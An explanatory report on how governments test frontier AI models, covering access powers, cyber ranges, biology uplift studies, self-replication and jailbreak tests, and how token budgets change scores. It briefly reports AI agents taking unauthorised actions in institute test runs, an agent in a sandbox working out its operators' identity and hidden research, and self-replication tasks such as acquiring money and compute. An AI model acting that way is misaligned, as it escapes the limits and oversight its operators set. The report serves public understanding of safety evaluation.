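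It is less clear whether the request explains the missing Mythos model. Mint reports that Anthropic appears to have followed the request, and ITPro reports that the company declined twice within a month to submit a model to the institute. Anthropic's explanation, that only American organisations had the model, is consistent with government pressure but doesn't prove it. According to Kommersant, the institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents across 122 test runs in August, 17 of them involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. Those results may have given the company another reason for caution.

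British officials played down the request and said the two governments were working closely on the issue. The timing of the request was awkward because the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had spent that week at the United Nations proposing a leading international role for the institute. In practice, the UK now needs the American government's consent as well as the developer's. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more to lose by angering the White House than by disappointing a British agency that can't penalise them.

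### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models (models that can do many kinds of task) to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means that they match the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add others. Cooley contrasts these public criteria with the classified American process. A company can work out whether its model is likely to qualify, though the amount of computation is only a rough guide to a model's abilities.

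The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model if a company's documents aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying with the Act, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and can demand access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

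If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can ask the company under Article 93 to reduce the risk. It can also ask a company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses access or ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a developer with 20 billion euros in turnover, the maximum fine would be 600 million euros.

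These powers are much stronger than those of the British or American testers, but a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch a model, and the Commission gets no automatic access before release. Its leverage comes from the developer's wish to sell in Europe, so it has little over a model offered only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Having a legal right of access also doesn't give the Commission the specialists it needs to run difficult tests, and by early November it had held these powers for only three months.

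### Should access be compulsory?

Supporters of voluntary access say it is quick. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, argued that the shorter window would let companies follow the framework without delaying releases, because they could run the government review alongside their other preparations. He stressed that the order meant calendar days rather than business days, Federal News Network reported. Officials can also change a voluntary arrangement faster than a legislature can change a law, which is useful when models improve every few months.

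Voluntary access may also make developers more candid. Testers need help from the company's engineers, and a company acting under a legal order might supply only what the law lists. This seems plausible, although the UK institute's experience in 2024 suggests that goodwill has not always produced deep access. Early access is an easier benefit to demonstrate. American agencies can see a covered model before its first outside users do, whereas the Commission's powers mostly apply once a model is on sale.

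The main argument for requiring access is that a voluntary system fails when a developer has the most reason to avoid testing. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. A developer that cooperates also bears costs that a less careful rival avoids. Without uniform rules, private evaluators also have less power than the companies they assess, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

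Governments can test a model without permission once it is on sale. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, covertly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. All four gave information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack, and experts judged the results viable, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. The office ran only one test on each model, so the results can't show how often this would happen. Covert testing is a good way to check the protections that ordinary users meet without giving the developer a chance to prepare. But it comes too late to prevent a dangerous release, and it can't show what a model would do with its safeguards removed.

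Opponents of mandatory testing worry that a government could use it to punish companies it dislikes. The American experience suggests that a voluntary system doesn't remove this danger. Secret criteria and informal requests leave officials wide discretion, while a published law would at least give companies rules to appeal to. Any government access, whether voluntary or compulsory, also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would be an attractive target for hackers.

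A legislature could make testing compulsory without introducing licensing, though much of the debate treats the two as the same thing. Developers would have to hand over their most capable models for testing but would still decide whether to release them. Companies could then no longer decline testing, and the requirement would hinder innovation much less than a permit system. Some proposals before Congress go some way in this direction. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would make pre-deployment evaluation mandatory for certain models, and a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 outlines security testing for frontier models. A similar British law would achieve less, because Parliament can set conditions for companies that sell in Britain but would struggle to obtain a model that an American company keeps in the United States at the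 US government's request.

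## What do the tests measure, and what does a result look like?

Government testers can't let a model attack a real hospital or help a stranger grow a dangerous virus, so they give it harmless tasks that need similar skills. A result is usually the share of those tasks that the model completes, compared with the score of a human expert or an earlier model. Most of the public results come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. Since then, AISI has published results for named models, mostly in cyber security.

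### Test formats, from the cheapest to the most realistic

Question sets are the least expensive kind of test. Staff put hundreds of questions to a model and score the answers automatically. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but open-ended questions give a fuller picture of what a model knows, so the AI Security Institute also uses those and has a second language model mark the answers. Specialists write the marking scheme, and staff compare the second model's marks with those of human experts. A high score shows that the tested model knows the subject, but not that it can finish a long job or that a beginner could use its advice. In 2024 the institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

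In capture-the-flag tasks, the model has to break into a system to find hidden text, which tests whether it can act on what it knows. These tasks are easy to score, but each one usually tests a single skill in isolation. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) discusses their limitations, including a lack of realism, limited complexity, and little of the monitoring that real defenders carry out.

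In long written tasks, the model writes a complete plan instead of a short answer. In biology, the plan is a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and it is scored from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means at least one essential part is missing. Language models do this marking too, so the institute tried some of the protocols in a real laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. A written plan can't show whether the reader has the equipment, materials and manual skill to carry it out.

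Specialists also test models by hand. They may work through a fixed scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, or give the model a broad goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far it gets. This can reveal things nobody thought to put in an automated test, but specialists are expensive and usually try each scenario only once.

In a cyber range, the model has to carry out a long attack on a simulated network, and failure at an early step can block all the later ones. Ranges are slow to build, so few exist. The UK institute had two in May 2026. Ranges are more realistic than capture-the-flag tasks but usually smaller and tidier than the networks of real organisations.

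Human uplift studies come closest to measuring what governments want to know. One group attempts a task with the model's help and another with existing tools, such as an internet search. The difference between the groups' results is the "uplift". These studies take a long time, and the organisers have to choose tasks that aren't harmful. The participants are volunteers, who may be less persistent than someone who wants to build a weapon. The institute uses the studies to work out what level of model ability is worrying, then tracks that ability with cheaper tests.

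| Domain | Danger | Main formats | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | A model breaks into networks, or helps someone to do it | Capture-the-flag tasks, cyber ranges | Experience or hours an expert would need |
| Chemistry and biology | A model helps someone make a weapon | Question sets, long written tasks, uplift studies | PhD-level specialists, or people with only the internet |
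| Autonomous work | A model copies itself or speeds up AI development without human control | Software and research tasks | Hours an expert would need |
| Safeguards | Someone gets harmful help from a protected model | Attacks by specialists | Hours the specialists need to get through |

### Cyber attack

The UK institute's capture-the-flag tasks have four levels of difficulty, and the hardest is for experts with at least ten years of experience. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

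The institute also measures a model's "time horizon". It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimated that the time horizon doubled every 4.7 months for models released between late 2024 and February 2026. The newest models exceeded that trend.

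These figures depend on how long the tasks take human experts, which is uncertain. The institute timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Models also fail at some tasks that people finish quickly, and they easily complete some that take people a long time, so a time horizon of 16 minutes doesn't mean that a model can do everything an expert can do in 16 minutes.

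By May 2026 the tasks had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The institute could tell that the model's time horizon was long but not how long. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also suggests that capture-the-flag tests may be close to their ceiling and recommends testing in environments with active defenders.

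### A full result: "The Last Ones"

"The Last Ones" is a cyber range that simulates an attack on a company's network. The model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database by exploring the network, finding weaknesses, obtaining login details and moving from one machine to another. The attack has 32 steps in nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), so testers can measure progress even when a model doesn't finish. The UK institute estimates that the whole attack would take a human 20 hours.

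In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of up to 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The three successful attempts account for 96 of Mythos Preview's roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average. Mythos Preview's main advantage was that it sometimes got past the later obstacles.

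Progress had been quick. In December 2025 the institute reported that models still had low success rates on the second and third of nine flags in one of its ranges. The institute didn't name the range, but it may well be The Last Ones, which also has nine milestones.

The institute then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference could partly be luck, but other evidence also suggests the newer version was stronger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the earlier version as very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber abilities and the newer one as much better at developing exploits (ways of using a software flaw to attack a system). Some of the public disagreement about Mythos Preview came from people comparing results for different versions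 without realising it.

The later checkpoint also finished the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a factory or power plant. The first version of Mythos Preview had failed this range because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that come before the industrial equipment. Its score of zero was therefore little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. This is a general problem with ranges, because a model that fails at one step is not tested on the next.

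### Why success on an undefended network doesn't transfer

The two ranges simulate small, undefended networks, and the model starts with access to the network. Setting off an alarm has no consequences, so the model can try one easily detected method after another until something works. On a defended network, security staff might respond to an alarm by disconnecting the machine the model was using or cancelling the login details it had stolen, and the model would have to start again.

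Long attacks are especially vulnerable to detection, so a perfect score on an undefended range could become a poor one against competent defenders. Suppose a model completes all 32 steps every time on an undefended network, but has a 5 per cent chance of being caught at each step on a defended one. It would get through the whole defended attack about one time in five (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). The 5 per cent is invented, and a fast model might finish before anyone responded to an alarm.

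Avoiding detection also seems to be a separate skill that has improved more slowly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's average success rate on simulated network attacks was 100 per cent, up from 94 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate rose from 85 to 100 per cent on finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51 to 52 per cent on evasion.

The UK institute responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", simulates a company that does commercially sensitive research. The institute built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the network's security design. The computers run software that blocks suspicious activity, and the institute did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The model gets only a goal, which is to gain administrator control over the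 research department's systems.

The institute spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median attempt took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

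This is much stronger evidence than the earlier ranges gave, but it isn't a test against a defended organisation. No person or AI system responded to the alerts. The testers switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. The whole network was on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services.

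A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, although they still had no login details. The institute called this a position of "assumed compromise", Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test therefore provides less evidence than planned about whether the models could break in from outside. The error probably doesn't explain the whole result, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed. The institute plans to test future models from both inside and outside the network.

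Zero Energy resembles one of the conditions for OpenAI's "Critical" cyber level. *Path to Astra* defines a model as reaching that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. OpenAI had already placed GPT-6 Astra at this level in September. The range supports that decision, though anyone who thinks a "hardened target" must have security staff could reasonably disagree.

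### From a cyber score to real harm

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. But he wrote that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A test on a simulated network can therefore understate the danger to badly run organisations and overstate it for well-defended ones.

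Simulations leave out other things that help attackers. In a range, the model usually starts on a clean network. RAND's researchers saw one model save time and money by building on the progress another model had already made in attacking a system. An organisation that only partly repairs the damage from one attack may be an easier target for the next. The UK institute also did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human hacker, though the two together might do better than either alone.

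Real attackers also have to get hold of a capable model. The institute tests under what AISI's *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters disabled. In the Zero Energy tests, it used models without the public versions' protections against cyber misuse. A criminal using a public version would have to get around these protections without being noticed.

That obstacle disappears once there is an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Haigh used a similar estimate of four to six months and expected open-weight models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027.

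### Chemistry and biology

The UK institute has two private question sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. The institute made the questions hard on purpose, so specialists with PhDs or similar experience scored 48 per cent in chemistry and 38 per cent in biology. Models overtook the specialists in biology in early 2024. By late 2025 the best model's score was about 60 per cent higher than the specialists', which works out at roughly 61 per cent.

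Models do even better at troubleshooting, or working out why an experiment has gone wrong. The specialists scored 44 per cent on the biology questions, and the best models scored roughly 83 per cent. Help with troubleshooting matters because beginners often get stuck on practical problems that textbooks don't cover. In mid-2025 a model also beat the specialists for the first time on questions that included photographs, such as a picture of a contaminated dish. A beginner who can't describe a problem in technical terms could send the model a picture instead.

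Models were weaker at longer design work. They could find the genetic sequences needed for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that researchers use in genetic engineering, but struggled to complete a design from start to finish. A model that answers separate questions well may still fail to complete a whole design, just as one that succeeds at single hacking tasks may still fail on a cyber range.

The most useful public finding comes from an uplift study. People without a scientific background tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus in the laboratory, some using leading AI models and others only the internet. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times higher in the group with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The study is good evidence that the models helped, but its estimate of how much is less precise.

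An odds ratio of 4.7 means that the odds of success were 4.7 times as high in the AI group as in the internet group, which is easy to misread as "4.7 times as many people succeeded". The ratio would imply a success rate of about 34 per cent in the AI group if 10 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, and about 82 per cent if half had. The danger is quite different in these two cases, and readers can't tell from the ratio alone which is closer to the truth.

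Writing a protocol is also much easier than carrying it out. On carrying one out, AISI reported only that beginners "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help (wet lab work involves handling chemicals or living material), and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The heavier users may have been more motivated, so this comparison doesn't show that the model caused their success. Transformer's headline, *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, is stronger than the published details support, though the unpublished data may well justify it.

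The institute's two newest publications in this field, both posted on 26 October 2026, are about specialised biological software rather than the abilities of general models. One examined whether AI coding agents can rebuild a restricted biological tool from a published description of it. If they can, limiting access to the original would give much less protection.

### Autonomous work and AI research

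Some tests measure the abilities a model would need to act outside human control or to speed up AI development by itself. The UK institute gives models software tasks, simplified AI research tasks and simplified versions of the steps a model would take to copy itself onto other computers. On software tasks that would take an expert at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in late 2023 and more than 40 per cent by mid-2025.

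Those scores are now well out of date. METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, found that this length was doubling about every 4.2 months for software work, according to the UK institute's May 2026 post. If that rate had continued from mid-2025 to December 2026, the length would have grown roughly 16-fold.

The institute tests for self-replication with a set of tasks called RepliBench, which include passing the identity checks of a financial service and buying computing power from a cloud company. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. Those two models were better at getting money and computing power than at installing a copy of themselves and keeping it running. To replicate in the real world, a model would have to do all of these things in order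 without anyone noticing, so an average of 60 per cent across separate tasks doesn't mean a 60 per cent chance of replicating.

In a newer experiment, described in April 2026, the institute put an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its own research platform. The agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, even though staff had initially tried to hide such information. One case can't establish a success rate, but it shows that a sealed test environment may reveal more than its builders expect.

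Governments have published especially little about how well models can do AI research. The 2024 joint tests included only a few tasks on improving machine-learning models. The Trends Report gives combined scores for simplified research tasks without naming the models. Tasks with a clear goal and a final score also leave out much of what researchers do, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

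### Safeguards

The main measure of safeguards is how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. In the comparison behind the roughly 40-fold improvement, an expert broke one model in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, while breaking the other took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute expects a beginner to need far longer.

The comparison was about biological misuse, which companies defend against more heavily than most other kinds of misuse. The institute often found it much easier to break the same model's protections against other harmful requests, and basic attacks still worked on some recent models. More capable models weren't reliably safer. Differences in general ability accounted for less than 10 per cent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, and the company's effort on defences seems to matter more.

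A successful jailbreak may not produce dangerous advice, because the model's answer may be wrong or too technical for the attacker to use. The institute therefore checks whether a jailbroken model answers about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards, and the universal jailbreaks it has found meet this standard. Readers need to consider safeguard tests and ability tests together, because a broken safeguard matters much less on a weak model than on a strong one.

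Expert hours may also become a less useful measure of a safeguard's strength. In February 2026 the institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks, the cost of running the software will be a better measure than the hours an expert would need.

### Which results the public sees

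Cyber results are by far the most open. The UK institute names the models, gives the number of attempts and describes the simulated networks, all without publishing a usable attack. Publishing the results also helps defenders, who then know to update their software or take old systems offline. After the Zero Energy test, Haigh advised repairing known flaws within hours instead of days.

In chemistry and biology, the institute publishes combined scores and leaves out the details of its most sensitive tasks to prevent misuse. This is reasonable, because an attacker who read that a model can help with a particular step would know where to use it, and people can't install an update against a pathogen as they can against a software flaw. The Trends Report also doesn't name models in any domain, because the institute wanted to show general trends rather than compare models or developers, so readers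 can't use it to find out whether a company released a model after a worrying result.

In the United States, the testing under Executive Order 14409 is classified and limited to cyber, so the public learns nothing from it about chemistry, biology or autonomous work. The US centre does publish some of its work. In July 2026, it and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that the model trailed the leading closed American models at cyber tasks. The assessment added to public knowledge of cyber abilities but not of the other domains.

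Models therefore appear from the published record to be advancing fastest in cyber, but this may partly reflect what governments are willing to publish. Readers of GPT-6 Astra's system card, for example, had no government biology score to compare with the developer's. The lack of recent biology scores does not show that models have stopped improving at biology.

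## How much does the effort put into a test change the score?

More effort can turn a failure into a success without any change to the model. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved a further 8 per cent or so of the UK institute's private cyber tasks after testers raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. In a later study, a budget about 600 times the usual size barely changed the score on a set of medical questions. The size of the effect depends heavily on the task, and also on the kind of effort testers add.

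### Ways to get more out of a model

The easiest way to raise a model's score is to rewrite the prompt. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a July 2025 post, recommends prompts that encourage a model to plan or to split a task into parts. These help because a language model produces each new piece of text from the text before it. Once it has written out the intermediate steps of a calculation, it can build on them instead of guessing the answer in one go.

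Tools and a scaffold let a model act as well as write, and some scaffolds run several copies of the model that criticise each other's work. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. Goemans, Altman and colleagues note in *Position* (2026) that it was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software flaw.

A larger token budget gives the model more room to reason, act and check its work. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports a small example from another field. An agent passed 1 of 8 attempts at two construction tasks with a limit of 115,000 output tokens, and 4 of 4 after the researchers doubled the limit. The instructions still stated the old limit, so the agent couldn't have planned for the extra tokens.

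Long attempts also run into the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Testers get around this with compaction. When the history of an attempt grows too long, the model summarizes it, and the software replaces the earlier messages with the summary. The model can then continue for millions of tokens, though it may lose details that it left out of the summary.

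Testers can also let the model try again. It can submit a new answer within the same attempt, where it can learn from what has already failed, or it can start over, where it loses that knowledge but also drops any mistaken idea it was stuck on.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further, for example on many solved tasks like those in the test. An attacker could realistically do this to an open-weight model. Testing a fine-tuned version of a closed model shows what someone could do with access that the developer normally controls.

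Removing refusals stops the model from failing tasks that it could have done, though it adds no knowledge or skill. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that staff at the UK institute reviewed 6,390 records of agents' test attempts and found problems including refusals and faulty use of tools.

### Five to twenty times more training?

The UK institute said in a 2025 post that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. The estimate goes back to a 2023 paper by Davidson, Denain and colleagues. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* compares very different techniques using a common unit, the "compute-equivalent gain". For a model trained with compute C and improved by some technique, the researchers estimated the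 compute C′ that a model without the technique would have needed to reach the same score. The gain is the ratio C′/C.

Toolformer, a fairly small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On those tests, the fine-tuning therefore helped as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Asking a model to think step by step was equivalent to a more than 9-fold increase on many benchmarks. Generating 100 solutions and letting a second model choose the best was equivalent to a more than 26-fold increase on a mathematics benchmark, but each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

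Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques improved scores by more than a 5-fold increase in training compute would, and some by more than a 20-fold increase. Many of these figures are lower bounds. They ran no experiments themselves, had little confidence in any single estimate, and warned that a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to others. The models they studied are now very old, and some of the techniques, such as basic prompting and tool use, are now so common that they hardly distinguish one test from another. The paper is still good evidence that cheap additions can matter a great deal, since fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, but its figures are not a sound basis for adjusting a 2026 model's score.

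### The study with Irregular

In March 2026 the UK institute and Irregular published a more direct test. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of its own private cyber tasks. The institute allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (a turn is one round of the model acting and seeing the result). Both condensed the history of each attempt so that the models could continue working.

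Recent models succeeded more often when given token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allowed. Older models also improved, but by less. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million. If that pattern held, reaching 55 per cent would take 1.25 billion tokens, another 25-fold increase.

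Attempts at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. Five attempts at each of 70 tasks would therefore cost about $3,500 per model, which is little for a government. The time that long attempts take may be a bigger problem when testers have only days before a release.

The study covered only cyber tasks, and the two teams made too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely. They also couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffolds. But the newer models gained more than the older ones with the same type of scaffold, so the gain must depend partly on the model.

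### The larger study

The UK institute then looked beyond cyber security in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which tested six models (three successive generations each from Anthropic and OpenAI) on five benchmarks. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether each answer was right, and five times with only confirmation that the answer had been saved. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the software stopped them once they had given essentially the same answer three times in a row.

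The staff added earlier results from the institute's capture-the-flag tasks and The Last Ones, both cyber tests. This brought the totals to 12 models and seven benchmarks, although only two models were tested on all seven.

The table shows the results for the five main benchmarks, averaged over the six models. Gains are in percentage points, except HealthBench's gain from a larger budget, which is in the benchmark's own points. The last column compares one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together use the same number of tokens. The ten attempts count as solving a task if any of them succeeds.

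| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Budget in the study | Gain from larger budget | Gain from resubmitting answers | One long attempt / ten shorter ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 66% / 72% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 67% / 70% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 63% / 65% |
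| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 42% / 61% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 50% / 78% |

On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread in gains between models was almost as large as the average gain. FrontierMath also had only 12 tasks. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, but their usual budgets were already large.

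AISI's publications appear to contradict each other because they measure from different starting points. *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July 2026, reports an improvement of about 25 per cent on the same two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million tokens to 10 million. The gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points start from the upper end of the usual budgets. Both measurements are fair, but a reader who saw only the summary might think that most published software scores were far too low.

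On HealthBench, models gained almost nothing from more tokens but a lot from resubmitting. A medical answer takes few tokens, so a model can submit several within the ordinary budget, and the first three submissions gave 90 per cent of the benefit. However, the study scores each attempt by the best answer submitted, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. When the staff counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, and most of all on HealthBench, where models could produce good answers but not reliably identify them.

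Telling a model whether its answer was right made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25 points with that feedback and 9 without it. Hackers often get such feedback because they can see whether an attack worked, but someone asking for advice on an experiment usually has no one to check the answer.

On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, by the study's generous definition, which requires a gain of only one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens. On The Last Ones, the scores of the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Mythos Preview, levelled off before 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview probably levelled off because it was completing most of the steps and had less left to gain.

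The staff used one simple scaffold throughout and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. Specialised software might have raised the scores further. They also checked 61 published sources of benchmark results and found that 42 didn't state a token limit. Readers of those 42 can't tell whether a low score came from a weak model or a low token limit.

### One long attempt or several short ones

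Testers with a fixed number of tokens have to choose between one long attempt at a problem and several shorter ones. A short attempt is useless if the model runs out of tokens before it reaches the difficult part. In the larger study, ten short attempts began to score higher than one long attempt when the total reached about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath, where each problem takes much longer.

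The newest models tended to gain least from splitting the budget into several short attempts. On FrontierMath, three of them did slightly worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. They seem better at noticing a mistake and changing course, so starting over helps them less. A tester who always gives models many short attempts will therefore tend to favour the older ones.

Long attempts have limits too. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares coding agents with trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer. After the first few compactions, the agents improved no faster than they would have by starting again. On one puzzle, splitting 100 million tokens across three sessions worked better than using them all in one session or splitting them across ten. Testers who report only the total budget therefore leave out how they divided it, which can change the score.

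### Longer tasks need more tokens

The UK institute also compared the time that tasks take people with the tokens they take models. It used 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, and found the cheapest successful attempt by any model at each one. The results roughly follow a power law:

tokens needed = a × (human time)ᵇ

Here a is a constant, and the exponent b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if b is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if b is 0.7. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. This is only a rough guide, because at these values of b an hour-long task should need 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not a thousand times as many.

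A fixed token cap therefore affects the longest tasks first. A model may fail them because it runs out of tokens, while short tasks finish well within the limit. AISI reported in May 2026 that with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest cyber tasks on every attempt. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt.

The Last Ones, which takes 20 hours of expert work, is a more extreme case. By July 2026, no model the institute had tested had finished it with a budget under 30 million tokens. That comes to about 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work, which fits the rule of thumb.

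The number is so high partly because an agent sends its whole history back to the model each time it acts, and software counts those tokens again each time. In one attempt from the power electronics study, the agent made 153 requests, and its history had grown to 164,000 tokens by the end, although each reply was only a few hundred tokens long. With an average history of 100,000 tokens, an agent would use up 30 million tokens in 300 actions. In an attack with 32 steps, it would have only about nine actions per step, including every failed idea.

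Human time is still an imperfect guide to the tokens a model needs. Mythos Preview needed no more than 2.5 million tokens for any of the six cyber tasks that take people eight hours or more. At the rate for The Last Ones, an eight-hour task would need about 12 million. Newer models may need fewer tokens, and a network with many machines probably requires more searching than a self-contained puzzle. The institute found considerable variation around the trend and has tested the trend only on cyber and software tasks.

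Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a model might use more tokens: the task is larger, or the model is spending ever more tokens for a slightly better result on the same task. If tokens rise in proportion to the time a person would need, the model's cost stays a constant fraction of the person's, and the extra tokens reflect the larger task. A tester who raises the token cap on long tasks is often only giving the model enough tokens to finish.

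### Newer models gain more

In the larger study's task-by-task analysis, newer models could solve more tasks than older ones on all six benchmarks. They solved tasks more reliably on five benchmarks and used fewer tokens on only four. Most of the progress therefore came from solving harder tasks, which a low cap is most likely to cut off.

Testing with a small token budget makes progress look slower than it is. In the UK institute's cyber tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. For the best models at the time, the estimate rose from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the institute's set, as described in May 2026, took 12 hours.

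For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 per cent steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives a doubling time of 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 days with the smaller one. The larger budget does not account for the whole difference from the institute's earlier estimate of 4.7 months, which covered a different period and left out the strongest new models. Even with the smaller budget, the newer doubling time is much shorter than 4.7 months.

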